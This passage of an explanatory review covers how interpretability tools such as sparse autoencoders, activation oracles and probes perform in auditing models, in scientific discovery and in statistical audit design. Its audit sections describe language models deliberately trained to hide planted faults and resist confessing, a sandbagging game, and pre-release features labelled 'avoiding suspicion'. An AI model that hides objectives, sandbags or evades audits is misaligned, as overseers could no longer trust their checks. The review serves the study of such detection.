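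The reason seems to be that a model encodes facts it doesn't use. Zhong and colleagues checked whether each tool's scores could separate the facts in a model's rule from the facts the model ignored. Relevance patching scores did this fairly well, while SAE feature scores did no better than chance. The model represents all ten facts because they are in the prompt, so an auditor who looks at active features will find facts that play no part in the decision.

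### Are planted faults like natural ones?

All these models were deliberately trained to have their faults. A fault that arises by accident may be harder to find because nobody planted it.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the representations of 33 finetuned models with those of the same models before finetuning. The differences revealed the subject of the finetuning, even on unrelated text. An auditor who detects such differences has found the training, but not necessarily the fault. According to the paper, these signals are "artificially strong" compared with those that ordinary, more varied training would leave.

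Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easy it is to detect. They gave small open models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easy the quirk was to detect should therefore come mainly from the planting method.

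An auditor using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's representations, identified the quirk in 41 per cent of attempts on the directly trained models. The rate was 16 per cent on 96 "student" models trained on text written by models with the quirk, although the students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers. It was about 11 per cent when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a fault might arise by accident. The researchers left SAEs out of their main results because they got little valid signal from them.

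Most of these figures also depended on comparing the model with an earlier version without the quirk. Auditors of a finished commercial model often don't have that earlier version, and the methods generally did worse without it.

AuditBench shows the same dependence on training. Across all tools, auditors found the behaviour in 51 per cent of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing, and in 22 per cent of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger protection. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical language models and found that the value of internal tools depended on the bias. All three tools helped an auditor find racial bias, but steering, which pushes the model's representation in a chosen direction, made age bias harder to find. Auditors who used only behavioural tests did best on models that tended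 to mention the bias themselves.

Planted faults are usually considered the easy case, but this may not hold for SAEs. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which fail on simple planted rules are unlikely to cope with real audits, so a failure is more informative than a success. But AuditBench and Pando both used SAEs trained before the fault existed. A natural fault may already be in the model when the SAE is trained, so the SAE has at least a chance to learn a feature for it. Some planted faults are also unusually well hidden, because researchers trained the models to conceal them.

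AuditBench contains one fault that nobody planted. A mistake in the training data caused some models to finish their own reply and then invent the user's next message. The researchers found this without using internal features, by having a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for anything they had not planted. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts, nearly all from models with the stronger training against confessing. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The fault was conspicuous, however, and scanning transcripts this way would not find one that appears once in a million conversations.

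### Feature evidence before a release

In 2026, developers used some of the same tools on models they were about to release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports its pre-release tests, lists SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles among the methods in its alignment assessment. Anthropic says it "experimented with" them as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Here Anthropic claims that the tools are useful, but not that the features account for everything the model does.

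Anthropic also used internal features in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far according to its system card. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, the company trained an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to pick out the features that influenced the output. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

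Zhong and colleagues tested a similar combination of gradients and SAE features on much smaller models and found no benefit. Anthropic's SAE had an advantage over theirs because Anthropic trained it on a version of the model under investigation. Still, a feature called "avoiding suspicion" could also respond to a detective story, so a reader would need to know how often it is active in harmless conversations.

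Like any incomplete explanation, this evidence supports a specific finding better than it supports a claim that the model has no hidden objective. The SAE covers one layer and, according to the summary, came from a snapshot taken late in training, so it could miss anything that changed afterwards.

### The only error rates there are

One defence of planted-fault tests is that they provide the only measured error rates for audits, which is largely true for missed faults. Calculating the share of faults an audit misses requires knowing the total, and nobody has a complete list of faults for an ordinary model. The detection rates from Adebayo and colleagues, AuditBench and the sandbagging game all come from planted faults, and there are no comparable figures for natural ones.

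Researchers can measure other kinds of error without planting faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of natural behaviour by changing a prompt and checking whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's new answer. This can expose a wrong explanation, but it can't show how many faults the auditor never suspected. The paper accepts planted faults for comparing tools, but says it is unclear whether gains measured with them carry over to natural behaviour.

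The planted-fault rates also vary too much to use any one of them as an estimate of the unknown rate. Activation oracles succeeded 41 per cent of the time when researchers planted quirks one way and 11 per cent when they planted them another way, although the resulting models behaved similarly. An auditor who reports that a method "detects 41 per cent of hidden faults" would therefore be describing its performance on faults planted in one particular way.

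These tests are better suited to comparing methods under the same conditions, and the language-model results of such comparisons are fairly consistent. SAE features added little or nothing to behavioural testing in AuditBench and Pando, and Szablewski and colleagues also got little from them. A developer who wants to rely on an SAE to conclude that a model has no faults would first have to show, on a set of models that includes some without faults, that the SAE finds faults that cheaper behavioural tests miss.

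## What do such explanations add to scientific discovery?

Scientists can search a model for patterns that people have not noticed yet, just as auditors search it for patterns it should not have learned. If a network predicts a disease from scans better than doctors can, it may have picked up a sign of the disease that no textbook describes. A concept taken from the network is then a hypothesis about what that sign is. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason to study systems that outperform people, since the patterns those systems find could be useful elsewhere.

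As in an audit, coverage matters mainly for claims that something is absent from the model. One new and correct concept is a discovery even if it explains little of the model, but a scientist who claims that the model has learned nothing new needs a limit on how much of it the concepts leave unexplained.

### From an explanation to a fact

Suppose a network predicts heart disease from photographs of the retina, and an explanation attributes its predictions to narrow blood vessels. A scientist who concludes that narrow vessels are a sign of heart disease is making three inferences:

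- From explanation to model: the network really uses the width of the vessels.
- From model to data: narrow vessels go together with heart disease in the dataset, including among patients the network did not train on.
- From data to world: the link holds for people in general and doesn't come from the way somebody collected the data.

Coverage and faithfulness measure only how well an explanation describes the model. Suppose the clinic with the sickest patients had a camera that made vessels look narrower. A perfectly faithful explanation with no residual would still include narrow vessels, and narrow vessels would still be associated with heart disease in the data, but the camera would have produced that association.

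The scientist can also measure vessel width in new patients without using the network. If the link holds in those patients, the discovery is valid even if the explanation was wrong about the network. An unfaithful explanation therefore does less harm in science than in an audit, as long as someone runs the experiment.

### A brain signature that was mostly sex

Earlier research had predicted binge drinking from the brain scans of European adolescents, and Rane and colleagues wanted to know whether a similar brain signature exists in middle-aged and older people. They applied ICON, their method for dividing a layer's variance among concepts, to two networks that read brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

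The dataset contained about 6,000 participants who reported binge drinking either at least weekly or never, with the two groups matched by age. The network classified 60.0 per cent of held-out participants correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Without an audit, researchers could mistake this result for evidence of a weak signature of drinking in the brain.

ICON divided the variance among 30 concepts, including health, income, cognitive tests and scanner settings, and the outcome itself. The share for sex grew steadily through the layers and was the largest at the output. Once ICON had accounted for sex, binge-drinking status explained essentially none of the remaining variance. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave importance to the outcome and to several health-related concepts such as body mass index. The probe alone could not show whether the network had also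 learned something about drinking.

To check, the researchers drew a second sample of about the same size in which sex did not correlate with binge drinking, and retrained the network with the same settings. Accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, so two thirds of the advantage over guessing was lost.

Sex is enough to account for the original result. Its correlation with binge drinking in the first sample was about 0.23, so if both sexes and both groups were equally common, someone who knew only each participant's sex could classify about 61 per cent correctly. The remaining 3.3 points might be a weak sign of drinking, but with about 1,200 held-out participants the margin of error is nearly 3 points. Rane and colleagues describe the retrained network as close to chance.

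The inferences from explanation to model and from model to data were both correct here, because the network relied on sex and sex was correlated with binge drinking in the sample. But that correlation can be found without brain scans, and the audit's contribution was to prevent a false discovery.

### Brain age and its leftovers

The other network estimates a person's age from a brain scan. The difference between this estimate and the person's real age is called the brain-age gap, and researchers hope it reveals brains that disease has aged faster than normal. The gap would be less useful if the network relied on scanner settings or social circumstances that correlate with age.

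Rane and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 people without a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. On 5,000 others, its age estimates were off by 2.89 years on average. ICON attributed about 77 per cent of the variance in the estimates to age and less than 1 per cent to the other concepts, and left about 22 per cent unexplained. The linear probe again ranked many concepts highly, with employment status just below age.

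The researchers took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age. Two concepts appeared on both lists, leaving eight, which the researchers tested in two ways.

The resampling test compared two groups of people with the same spread of ages. The concept kept its natural correlation with age in one group, and balancing the sample removed that correlation in the other. A network that used employment status as a stand-in for age should make larger errors in the balanced group.

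The conditional independence test checks whether the estimate still varies with a concept after accounting for age and the seven other concepts. It can detect much weaker dependence.

| Concept | ICON's rank | Probe's rank | Resampling test | Independence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the scan | 1 | – | not possible | dependence |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | no effect | dependence |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 3 | – | no effect | dependence |
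| Scanner table position | 4 | – | no effect | none found |
| Systolic blood pressure | 5 | 5 | no effect | none found |
| Household income | – | 4 | no effect | none found |
| Sex | – | 2 | no effect | none found |
| Employment status | – | 1 | not possible | none found |

"No effect" means no statistically significant one. The largest average change in error was 0.069 years, or about 25 days. Two concepts could not be resampled because some age groups lacked the participants needed, such as retired people in the youngest group.

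The independence test supported exactly the three concepts that ICON ranked highest. This match is weaker evidence for ICON's ranking than it appears, because ICON's scores for ranks two to five all round to 0.001 and blood pressure narrowly missed significance (P = 0.0065, threshold 0.0063). The evidence against the probe is stronger, because neither test supported any of the three concepts that only the probe ranked in its top five.

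None of this shows that the brain-age gap measures disease. The 22 per cent that the concepts leave unexplained matters most for that question. Suppose the network estimates an age of 52 for one 55-year-old and 60 for another. Their age can't explain the difference, and the other 29 or so concepts explain almost none of such differences across the dataset. If the gap does measure disease, most of the evidence must be in the unexplained share.

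But the same share also contains the network's random errors. For example, another scan a week later might give the second person an estimate of 57. The share also includes anything that ICON's linear method can't capture, such as a tendency to underestimate the oldest participants' ages more than other participants' ages.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by scanning the same people twice, which would show how much of the leftover is noise, and by fitting a nonlinear model of age and the listed concepts, which would account for some of the nonlinear part. If the remainder predicted who later became ill, researchers would have reason to look for a new concept there.

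McGrath and colleagues found a meaningful pattern in the errors of a probe trained on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In the published version of their study (2022), the probe used AlphaZero's representation of a position to predict the score that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, would give it. Among the positions where the probe was most wrong, it favoured White more than Stockfish did in 12, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

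The researchers suggest that this is because AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the recapture. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its scoring formula doesn't need to. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it concerns the network rather than chess. But the researchers would not have looked for it if they had treated the probe's errors as noise.

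### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Most of what McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero was familiar to chess players. Probes could read many human concepts from the network, and its implicit piece values settled close to the usual ones. The researchers also factored its representations without using human concepts, and most of the factors in the later layers "remain unexplained". Since AlphaZero plays better than any person, many of these factors might represent ideas that are new to chess players.

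Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for it. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected, and looked for a direction v that satisfies

v · (representation in the preferred line) ≥ v · (representation in a rejected line)

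at each move they compared. Among the directions that qualify, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which keeps the concept simple. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero seems to be avoiding.

This produces many directions, some of which represent known ideas or fit only one position. To filter them, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. In the examples they report, students learned much more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

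They then checked for novelty by reconstructing each concept's direction twice, once from AlphaZero's representations of its own games and once from its representations of human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of concepts passed both filters.

The final test had four participants, all grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards, and all four improved.

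In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster had solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying it and solved two of four afterwards.

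Scores rose on 8 of the study's 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The researchers report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for these results. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the paper suggests.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may have primed the grandmasters to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. The study included a comparison with random positions for the student networks but not for the grandmasters. Testing a second group who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would help settle the question.

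The evidence that these explanations describe the model is weaker than the teaching results suggest. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that AlphaZero solved more of the matching puzzles when concept directions inside it were strengthened, but this test used known concepts that already had labelled puzzles. Teaching a new concept to a student shows that the selected positions have something learnable in common, not that AlphaZero uses that particular direction. The researchers also describe their concepts as a subset of all possible ones, so the study can't establish how much of AlphaZero's play is new to people.

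A chess player can accept that uncertainty, because a good plan works regardless of where it came from. The rules of chess are fixed and complete, and anyone can check a line of play with a strong engine, but biologists have no comparable engine for checking ideas about cells.

### Protein features without a name

Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Several groups have trained SAEs on them, and *PairSAE* (2026) cites similar work on Evo 2, a genome model.

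*RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold and answers questions about what they do. Its SAE, with 16,384 features, left 9 per cent of the variance unexplained on proteins held out from training. The researchers compared the features with annotations of 100,000 proteins in the Swiss-Prot reference database. The annotations cover more than 9,000 known concepts, such as protein families and binding sites. Only 13.7 per cent of the active features matched a concept well enough to get a label, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detect a known family or domain (a part that recurs in many proteins).

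The SAE captures 91 per cent of the variance, but most of its features have no name. Some may respond to biology that nobody has described. Others may respond to known biology missing from the database, or to fragments that reflect how the SAE divided up the representation.

By contrast, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports a description for every feature in a dictionary of the same size, trained on another protein model. GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions and assigned 2,984 features to ligand-binding sites, where other molecules attach, and 3,096 to structural motifs. The difference between 13.7 and 100 per cent is probably due more to the labelling than to the models, because a language model can write a description of almost any feature, including one that matches nothing in a database.

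*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the labels that a language model proposes for features of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. The method turns each label into a prediction that could prove false. If the label is "binds zinc", the feature should be active on zinc-binding proteins that were not used to produce the label. Passing the test supports the label, but the test only works for biology that somebody has already recorded. To confirm a new function, a biologist would have to change the amino acids on which the feature is active and measure what happens to the protein.

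Labelling features from a database also illustrates the general objection that people recognise what they already know and overlook the rest. *ProtSAE* (2025) goes further by training the SAE with known annotations. This may make the features easier to interpret, but it also steers them towards existing categories. In a protein model, the unknowns that Peng and colleagues hope to find with SAEs are more likely to be among the features that match no known annotation. A biologist could start with the unlabelled features whose removal most changes the model's predictions.

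Schut and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by filtering for novelty and teaching with examples instead of names, but familiarity still interfered. In the earlier version of their study, they report that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

### When equally good models disagree

Suppose two networks predict heart disease equally well, one from the width of the blood vessels and the other from the colour of the retina. Faithful explanations would correctly identify the concept each network uses, but they would not show which concept matters in the body.

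McGrath and colleagues compared four AlphaZero training runs that differed only in their random starting point. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies, a knight move and a pawn move, which many experts consider equally good. The table gives the probability that each network assigned to each move before any search.

| Training run | Knight move (%) | Pawn move (%) |
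|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 92.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 85.8 |

A scientist with only one of these networks might have concluded that one reply is far better. The researchers compared the networks and take their disagreement as support for the experts' view that neither reply has a decisive advantage, which no single network revealed.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret when they learn from the same data. Rane and colleagues trained a second network, with a different design, to detect binge drinking, and it also relied mainly on participants' sex. An accident of training or design is therefore unlikely to explain this shortcut, and they conclude that it probably came from the data. If sex had been missing from their list of concepts, the two networks' similar results could have been mistaken for independent evidence of a brain signature of drinking.

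## What must an audit show before its verdict supports trust?

Unlike a biologist, who can test a doubtful explanation in the laboratory, a hospital buying a diagnostic model usually has only the auditor's report to go on. The report therefore needs eight kinds of evidence to rule out the known ways its verdict could be wrong.

| What the audit must show | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, the model version and the range of inputs | The hospital applies a verdict about adults to children |
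| Coverage on held-out inputs, with the residual for each decision | The model relies on something that no listed concept accounts for |
| Evidence that the model uses the concepts | The auditor reports a shortcut that the model encodes but ignores |
| Measured detection and false-alarm rates | A method that misses most faults passes a faulty model |
| Repeatability | A second auditor with the same method gets a different list of concepts |
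| Labels that hold on new inputs | A concept called "livery" is really the colour of the road |
| Protection against an interested party | The developer shows the auditor a different model |
| A new audit after the model changes | The hospital trusts a model that nobody has examined |

Coverage scores, concept edits and planted-fault tests can supply the evidence on coverage, on whether the model uses the concepts, and on the audit's error rates. They don't help if the audit's claim is vague, if the concepts change whenever someone repeats the analysis, or if the auditor tested the wrong model.

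### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a developer says that its chest X-ray model "does not rely on the scanner label". An auditor can't test this until someone specifies how the label will be changed, how often the diagnosis may change in response, and for which patients. A testable version would be "In version 2.1, the diagnosis changes on fewer than 1 in 1,000 adult X-rays from these four hospitals when we replace the scanner label with another scanner's."

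*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines success for this kind of audit, in which the auditor sends the model pairs of inputs that are identical except for one feature, here the label. If the model responds differently to the two inputs in more than a share ε of all such pairs, the auditor must flag it with probability at least 1 − δ. If the model never responds differently, the auditor must never flag it. The definition sets no requirement when the share is above zero but no more than ε, because a limited number of tests may or may not detect the difference.

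The simplest auditor draws pairs at random and flags the model if any pair gets two different answers. If the model reacts to a share ε of pairs, the chance that n independent pairs all miss the problem is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = (1 ÷ ε) × ln(1 ÷ δ). For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, n is 2,996 pairs. An auditor who tests 3,000 independent pairs and sees no change can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model reacts to at most about 0.1 per cent of such pairs. The same calculation applies to any failure that shows in a single output, such as a missed tumour, except that the auditor needs 3,000 inputs instead of pairs.

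At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a hospital that takes 200,000 X-rays a year could still have 200 affected diagnoses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a fault. Random testing would also miss a fault that someone had designed to appear only when a scan contains a password, since no ordinary scan contains it.

The limit applies only to inputs like the ones the auditor drew. If no scans came from a fifth hospital, the tests provide no evidence about that hospital. The limit is also looser for small groups within the sample. If 30 of the 3,000 pairs came from a mobile scanning unit, the clean result only limits the rate for that unit to 9.5 per cent. To support a limit of 0.1 per cent for every group, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs from each one.

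The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 scans came from 300 patients with ten scans each. If the model treats all of a patient's scans alike, the auditor has in effect run only 300 tests, and the limit rises to 1 per cent.

### Would a second auditor find the same concepts?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than the traditional design did, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide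 up a representation, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. A person can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east, or equally well by its distance north-east and north-west. Similarly, if a model stores information in a two-dimensional subspace, two SAEs may learn different pairs of directions for it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied an artificial model whose true features they knew, and found that SAEs from different training runs could recover the same subspace but not the same individual features.

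They also estimated how likely each SAE feature was to reappear in another SAE they had trained independently. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the representation and predict the output. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. An auditor who finds a stable and influential feature therefore has better evidence than the 30 per cent figure suggests.

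This is less reassuring for claims that a fault is absent. A hidden fault triggered by a rare phrase could depend on the kind of feature that appears in some training runs but not others. The feature's average effect would be small because the phrase is rare, even if its effect was large whenever the phrase appeared. Suppose such a feature turns up in 30 per cent of dictionaries. An auditor who trains one dictionary has a 70 per cent chance of missing it, and one who trains five independent dictionaries still has a 17 per cent chance.

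An auditor who relies on a sparse autoencoder should train several and report how often each concept reappears across them. If individual features change but the subspace they span doesn't, the auditor should make the claim about the subspace.

Changing the seed is only one check, because concept explanations can also change with the example pictures, the auditing dataset and the layer, as Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues note in *ConceptSMILE* (2026). A method without randomness will return the same list every time, even when another list would describe the model equally well. In the toy network, livery's contribution depended on which other concept was on the list, although each calculation was repeatable. The auditor should try at least one other reasonable list of concepts and report only the conclusions that hold for every list tried.

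### Does ConceptSMILE test the explanation or the diagnosis?

ConceptSMILE is a procedure for auditing concept explanations, and Mollapour and colleagues tested it on 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public datasets. The three concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concept scores came from two existing systems: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, which answers written questions about pictures.

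The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions, made 50 copies with different regions blacked out, and recorded how the concept scores changed. For each concept, they trained a surrogate, a small model that predicts the change in score from which regions are missing. The surrogates explained 85 per cent of the variance in these changes for MedSAM and about half for Qwen2.5-VL.

The study included no diagnostic model, so the surrogate tests the explanation. A high score means that the concept scores respond predictably to masking. They could still be responding to the wrong thing, as a lesion detector would if it reacted to the date stamp on a photograph. A high score also doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on the concept scores.

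The study's results show that these properties don't always occur together. On one of the four datasets, the surrogate explained 89 per cent of the variance in MedSAM's lesion scores. The researchers also used it to rank regions by their importance for the lesion score, and compared the ranking with reference labels for clinically relevant regions. The AUC was 0.18, where random ranking would give 0.5, so the clinically relevant regions mostly ranked below the others.

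The procedure gives more useful evidence about repeatability. Adding a date to the photographs hardly changed MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc, which had an overlap of 0.96 to 0.98 with the originals, where 1 means identical. For blood vessels, the overlap was about 0.7 with a date and between 0.25 and 0.43 with a hospital logo. A clinic whose camera prints a logo could therefore get a different explanation for the same eye.

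Mollapour and colleagues say that their results are not causal proof and that their study is too small for clinical validation. To audit a diagnostic model this way, they would also need to record how the diagnosis changes when they remove regions. Even then, the diagnosis and the concept score might both depend on the same region for different reasons, so the auditor would still need to edit the concept itself.

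### Do the labels predict anything?

A label implies a prediction about inputs nobody has looked at yet. If a concept stands for livery, knowing this should help someone guess what the model will do with a new van.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested this for text classifiers, using language models instead of human participants. The language model first reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the classifier's important concepts. It then studies examples of the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output on new texts, without any explanation. Its score is the share of outputs it predicts correctly.

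Using a language model made large comparisons affordable. Running 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini cost about 7 dollars. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind ICE, did best overall. Singular value decomposition scored higher on several standard measures but produced concepts that were less useful for predicting the classifier's behaviour.

The follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), broadly reproduced the ranking of methods but found that explanations made little difference to how well a language model predicted the classifier's answers. On several datasets, the language model scored above 0.7 from only the task description and class names. The classifier was right about half of the test texts and wrong about the other half, so always giving the correct answer would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, the language model must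 also have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts mislead both.

In one task, the classifier had to distinguish biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. An SAE produced a concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while singular value decomposition produced one with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". The language model's average score was 0.712 with either method, so a good score doesn't show that the labels were informative.

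Researchers can replace the class names with "Class_1" and "Class_2" so that the language model can't do the task itself. But then an explanation can score well by revealing which profession Class_1 is. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that only named the predicted class, which beat every real method despite containing no information about how the classifier worked.

They recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, comparing every method with this kind of giveaway, and using several language models. Three of the four language models they tried benefited slightly from explanations, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. An auditor could also shuffle the labels among the concepts and repeat the test. If the predictions are just as good, the labels aren't helping.

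The description test, in which a language model guesses a feature's activity from its label, also has problems. Li and colleagues ran it twice on the same features of Pythia-70M, and the correlation between the two runs' label scores was below 0.9, the minimum they adopted from psychological testing.

Three people rated how clear each feature was, and their ratings agreed more with one another (an average rank correlation of about 0.76 between pairs) than with the label score. The label score agreed moderately with their ratings of the texts that activate a feature (0.54), but hardly at all with their ratings of the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce (0.09). A label can therefore describe a feature's inputs well but give little information about its effect on the model's output.

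Li and colleagues also found that measures of a feature's readability had correlations of only 0.0 to 0.3 with measures of its effect on the output. In that model, at least, a clearly labelled feature was not much more likely to matter to the output than an obscure one. An auditor who discards unreadable features may therefore discard some of the most influential ones.

### When the developer supplies the answers

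Explanations can greatly reduce the work in an honest audit. Yadav and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers, which output yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum of the input's features passes a threshold. The developer answers each query and gives a counterfactual, the nearest input that would get the opposite answer.

For these classifiers, the smallest change that flips the answer is always proportional to the weights. Suppose a loan model refuses an application with an income of 30, debts of 12 and a postcode score of 7. The counterfactual has an income of 34, debts of 10 and the same postcode score, so the weight on the postcode score must be zero. One query shows this with certainty, whereas random testing needed 3,000 pairs for a limit of 0.1 per cent.

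Other kinds of explanation save fewer queries. An anchor is a region around an input in which the model nearly always gives the same answer. In the worst case, the region extends only away from the threshold, and the auditor learns nothing beyond the answer itself. But with typical anchors, on a dataset of adults' incomes, an auditor learned the weights more accurately than one without anchors and used fewer than half as many queries.

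A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple tests, and the explanation is the path the input took through them. One tree for predicting credit default had 1,030 nodes. An auditor who used the paths needed an average of 54 queries to find out that the tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

The one-query proof does not carry over to deep networks, because their counterfactuals show which features matter near one input, and other features may matter elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the developer tells the truth.

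If the explanations may be false, checking them can take more samples than they save. By a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality), an auditor needs about 18,400 samples to measure an anchor's reliability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. Random testing needs only 300 pairs to detect, with the same confidence, a feature that matters in 1 per cent of cases. Yadav and colleagues therefore think that when a developer is likely to lie, testing without explanations is better than using anchors and verifying them.

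No set of queries can expose a developer who answers all of them from a different, cleaner model. Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the auditor's queries. The buyer would also need to know that the third party has the same version as the hospital, which a digital fingerprint of the weights can establish.

Queries cannot settle some claims about a model, even when everybody is honest. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that give the same answer to every input must either both have it or both lack it. Whether the diagnosis changes with the scanner label is testable, but whether the representation contains any trace of the patient's sex is not, because a model could store the patient's sex in a number that its final layer multiplies by zero. Removing that number would leave every output unchanged.

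An auditor needs access to the model's internals to check such a claim. With the weights, the auditor can also measure the residual, delete concepts and train several dictionaries without relying on explanations from the developer. Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their models confidential. Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that could allow a model to be audited while it stays secret, but they leave adding these proofs to their framework for future work. Until then, the auditor could examine the model on the developer's own computers under a confidentiality agreement.

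An auditor of a commercial model may need written permission even for a behavioural test, which requires only ordinary access. Mollapour and colleagues had hoped to include Google's Gemini in their retinal study, but dropped it because sending many altered versions of the same pictures appeared to trigger the provider's safety or usage restrictions.

A developer can also mislead buyers by choosing which audit to publish. A model that fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests in an audit. If the developer pays for ten such audits, each with fresh inputs, the chance that at least one will find no failures is 40 per cent. Registering every audit before it starts would reveal the ones the developer didn't publish.

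### The Neural Concept Verifier

Another protection is to train a classifier against misleading evidence. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing tool that turns each picture into a list of concept values, then trains three networks together. Merlin selects a few concepts that should help with the classification, and Morgana selects the same number to cause a mistake. Arthur receives one of these selections without being told which network made it, and either names a class or abstains.

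Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from developing a code. Suppose Merlin selected "grass" for every picture of a cat, and Arthur learned that "grass" means cat. Arthur would classify the cats correctly, but the explanation would be worthless. Since pictures of dogs often contain grass too, Morgana could select "grass" for a dog and get the answer "cat". To avoid this mistake, Arthur has to stop treating grass as proof of a cat.

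Turan and colleagues measure success with two conditions:

- Completeness is the share of inputs for which Arthur gives the correct class from Merlin's selection. (It is a kind of accuracy, unlike the model completeness of Kůr and colleagues.)
- Soundness is the share of inputs for which Arthur either gives the correct class or abstains when it receives Morgana's selection.

Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone. For example, a classifier that always abstained would have perfect soundness but zero completeness. On ImageNet, an older version that selected pixels instead of concepts had 99.7 per cent soundness but only 35 per cent completeness. The concept version reached 99.9 per cent soundness and 67 per cent completeness, while an ordinary ResNet-50 was 76 per cent accurate.

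If both errors are small, an existing theorem limits how uninformative Merlin's selections can be. Their precision for a class is the chance that another picture with the same selected concept values gets the same answer to the question "does this belong to the class?". With a completeness error ε_c and a soundness error ε_s,

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − r ε_s ÷ (1 − ε_c + r ε_s ÷ B)

where B measures how unequal the classes are in size (1 means equal). The number r is large if Morgana is much worse than Merlin at finding convincing concepts. It is also large if the concepts that Merlin uses are concentrated in a few pictures of one class but spread over many pictures of the other.

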